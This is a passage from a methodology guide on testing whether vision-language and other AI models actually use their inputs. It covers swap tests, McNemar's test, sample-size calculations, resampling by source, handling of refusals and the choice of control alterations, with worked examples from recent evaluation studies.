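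The raw rate at which answers change when the input is altered does not by itself measure input use. Repeating the same input shows how often answers change at random. When an alteration keeps the correct answer the same, the change rate also includes the model's reactions to irrelevant differences. When an alteration reverses the correct answer, the rate includes both of these and the model's response to the evidence. Subtracting the same-answer change rate from the opposite-answer rate, as SSP does, leaves the part that follows the evidence, provided that the two alterations are otherwise equally large.

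### Scoring both alterations together

For a yes-or-no question that the model first answered correctly, the two alterations have four possible outcomes:

| Answer after the same-answer alteration | Answer after the opposite-answer alteration | Altered versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Changed | Both |
| Kept | Kept | One |
| Changed | Changed | One |
| Changed | Kept | Neither |

If the changes have nothing to do with the evidence, the first and last outcomes should be equally common. McNemar's test checks this. Let $b$ be the number of items with the first outcome and $c$ the number with the last. The test statistic is

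$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The items in the middle rows drop out, because the model gave the same answer to both altered versions. When $b+c$ is small, an exact version of the test calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce so uneven a split.

The same test can compare a model's results before and after one alteration. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding buttons and other elements on web pages, then altered the pages without changing which element was correct. Restyling the pages switched 14.9% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, and zooming out to 70% switched 15.5%. But zooming turned 485 right answers wrong and only 241 wrong answers right, while restyling was much more balanced, with 378 turned wrong and 320 turned right. McNemar's test was significant in nine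 of 12 comparisons for zooming and one of 12 for restyling.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose we estimate from a pilot that a model changes 20% of its answers under the opposite-answer alteration and 10% under the same-answer one. If the changes are independent, the variance of the difference for one item is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.25$, so the standard error over $n$ items is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.

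The evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% level if it really is ten percentage points. The standard formula, which appears in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 196.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 196 items, we expect about 35 answers to change only under the opposite-answer alteration and 16 only under the same-answer one, which gives a $z$ of about 2.7. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more items. For change rates of 15% and 10%, the evaluator needs about 683.

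Assuming that answer changes under the two alterations are independent usually overstates the standard error, because the answer to a borderline question is likely to change under either one. With a correlation of 0.3, 140 items are enough. In the chest X-ray audit, the standard error of Mistral-Small-4-119B's SSP was 1.3 points; it would have been about 1.75 if the changes had been independent.

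Two mistakes can make the test too small. The first, which Kotawala warns about, is a shortcut that adapts a formula for separate groups of items and gives roughly half the correct number, here 97 instead of 196. The second is to overlook that the 196 includes only items that enter the analysis. If the evaluator analyses only the questions that the model first answers correctly, and the model's accuracy is 60%, the test needs about 327 questions to supply 196.

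With very few items, even a completely one-sided result may not be significant. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared automated and human judges on groups of at most eight recordings. An analysis that treated the two judges' results as independent flagged seven of 48 comparisons, but only two were significant under the exact McNemar test. If two judges disagree on five recordings and the same judge detects the problem every time, a split this uneven would still occur by chance 6% of the time.

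Repeating each item makes a test more sensitive without new material. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise from the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to a given question. When two models are compared on the same questions, the noise in their answers is usually larger, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models would have to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Comparing their results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a swap test, the evaluator can collect several answers to each version of an item and average them before comparing the versions.

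### Items that share a source

Ten answers about one patient give less information than one answer about each of ten patients. The 4,680 restyling comparisons in *GUI-Perturbed* come from only 390 tasks, each used 12 times. Treating them all as independent makes the split of 378 to 320 significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, but this overstates the evidence.

A common solution is to resample whole sources:

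1. Draw as many patients, buildings or documents as the test contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep all the items that belong to each one, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In *CrossProjection*, Sol picked the correct object from a list more often than it located the same object without one. The difference was 32 points on 134 objects from 22 buildings. Resampling whole buildings gives an interval from 21 to 46 points, whereas treating the objects as independent would give about 23 to 41. Resampling by source requires a reasonable number of sources, and *CrossProjection* gives no intervals for groups of objects from 14 or fewer buildings.

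### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can often find a subgroup or threshold that seems to show an effect. The written plan should therefore specify the items, replacement inputs, prompt wording, treatment of refusals, main comparison and smallest difference that would matter.

The study of mechanical limits separates comparisons specified in writing before the main runs from exploratory ones. It also uses Holm's method to correct for the number of tests. With 40 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. Without a correction, 40 tests of effects that don't exist would produce two significant results on average.

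Researchers who claim that a model ignores its input need to specify the smallest difference that would matter. A test that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. Mistral-Small-4-119B's SSP is better evidence because its interval, −1.0 to 3.9, makes an effect much above four points unlikely. An effect can also be significant but modest. In the chest X-ray audit, Qwen3-VL-32B's balanced accuracy was 7.7 points above that of the model given no image. This difference was clearly above zero but also clearly within the ten-point margin the researchers used to treat two systems as equivalent.

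### Refusals and invalid answers

Some responses contain no usable answer, and the rule for handling them can change the result. Lotfinia and colleagues reported these responses separately, and counting them as errors lowered the text-only control's accuracy by 5.5 points.

A program that extracts the answers can also introduce errors. Without the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA-Med-7B gave almost no usable answers. The few that the program found were all "no", taken from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". In *CrossProjection*, the model Pixtral scored only 5.3% on questions with two options because most of its responses did not follow the required format.

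When a model in a swap test switches from an answer to a refusal, it has neither given a correct new answer nor shown that it ignored the new input. The safest approach is to report refusals as a separate outcome for each alteration and to show how the main result changes if they count as errors.

### Alterations that change too much

A model may react to an edit because the edit looks artificial. *GUI-Perturbed* checked every page by hand and kept a task only if all four versions had a realistic context, a correctly marked target and an unambiguous instruction. It also helps to make the same-answer edit with the same tool as the answer-changing edit, at the same size and in a comparable place.

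Where the control rectangle is placed can matter a lot. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered an unmarked area of an X-ray as a control, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 15.3% of its correct answers if the rectangle was in a comparable part of the chest, but only 5.6% if it was in a corner of the image. Using the corner as the control would have made the effect of hiding the evidence seem about ten points larger.

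Replacement inputs from other cases can also differ in irrelevant ways, and stricter matching leaves fewer usable replacements. In one dataset of medical images, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found only 427 acceptable pairs among 127,995 candidates. In 104 of those pairs, the question contained the text of the correct option, so a model might have answered without the image. Another dataset yielded only 52 pairs, too few for the sample size calculated above. An evaluator may have to choose between a large, loosely matched test and a small, closely matched one, and it is often best to report both.

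### Items the model first got right

Many tests use only items that the model answered correctly with the original input, because a changed answer is then easy to interpret. But some of those correct answers were lucky. Terra first got 46 items right, then got ten of them wrong when it received the same input again. An evaluator who had altered the input between the runs might have attributed that 22% loss to the alteration.

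Selecting only answers that are initially correct and confident can also leave very little to analyse. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, made this selection before studying how three medical and general models respond as images become noisier or more blurred. MedGemma gave such answers to between 33% and 59% of the questions, depending on the dataset. LLaVA-Med never exceeded 2%, and Ovis gave none and declined every question in one dataset. The main results therefore describe one model, and only on the questions it initially answered correctly and confidently.

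Calculating the change rates over all items, including those the model first got wrong, doesn't solve the problem. If the model first answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, it should change its answer when the correct one stays the same and keep it when the correct one changes. This is the reverse of what it should do on items it first got right, so the effects of the two groups partly cancel. In the chest X-ray audit, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and RAD-DINO changed 38% to 45% of all their answers under the opposite-label swap and 26% to 31% under the same-label swap. Each model's difference between the two rates is much smaller than its SSP for the items it first got right.

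It is better to check, for every item, whether the answer to each altered version is correct. Pair accuracy over the two versions then doesn't depend on the original answer.

### Averages over different kinds of items

Suppose a model changes half of its answers when the input is altered to reverse the correct answer, and hardly any when the alteration leaves the correct answer the same. The model may use the evidence on half of the items and not on the rest, or it may have an even chance of responding to the change on every item. Running each altered item several times can distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, the same items will change each time, and if the second is right, the items that change will vary between runs. If the same items keep changing, breaking the results down by question and case may show what those items have in common.

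A breakdown by subgroup also needs both swaps. Gemma-4-26B changed 61.2% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap when the patient was under 50, but 48.3% when the patient was 70 or older. Its change rate under the same-label swap fell by the same 12.9 points, from 26.7% to 13.8%, so the model may simply give more stable answers about older patients rather than use their X-rays less. The comparison is approximate because the published same-label rates by age include some questions that the opposite-label rates don't.

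The groups compared in a test may contain different kinds of cases. When researchers hid the marked area of X-rays, 72.1% of Gemma-4-26B's answers changed for X-rays taken from back to front, against 21.0% for those taken from front to back. But the two groups had different proportions of each finding, and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

A report that includes a human score should also describe how people saw the inputs. Kang and colleagues found that people scored 66.9% when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, but 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

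### Choosing a test

The tests measure different things, so an evaluator with a limited budget may need only some of them. For a commercial model whose internals are secret, repeated inputs and the two matched alterations are usually the best value.

| Question | Test | Cost | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could some rule score well without the input? | Train a competitor on the questions alone | Correct answers and a training run | The models that score well ignore the input |
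| Does the model beat one prediction for everybody? | Score the average or most common answer to each question | Almost nothing | A model that loses to the average knows nothing about individuals |
| Can this model answer without the input? | Remove the input, with and without telling the model | One or two extra runs | A model that can answer without the input ignores it when it is there |
| How often do answers change at random? | Repeat identical inputs | At least one extra run | A model with stable answers uses the input |
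| Do answers follow the evidence? | Swap in inputs with the same and the opposite correct answer | Two extra runs and a correct answer for every replacement | The model uses the right part of the input |
| Does the model use one particular detail? | Edit that detail, and make a similar edit that leaves the answer unchanged | Making and checking the edits | A model that fails never detected the detail |
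| Does the model rely on the marked evidence? | Hide the evidence, then an equal area elsewhere | Expert markings and two extra runs | A model that keeps its answer has ignored the evidence |
| Where inside the model does the information get lost? | Probes and causal swaps | Access to the model's internal states | Information that a probe can find must affect the answer |
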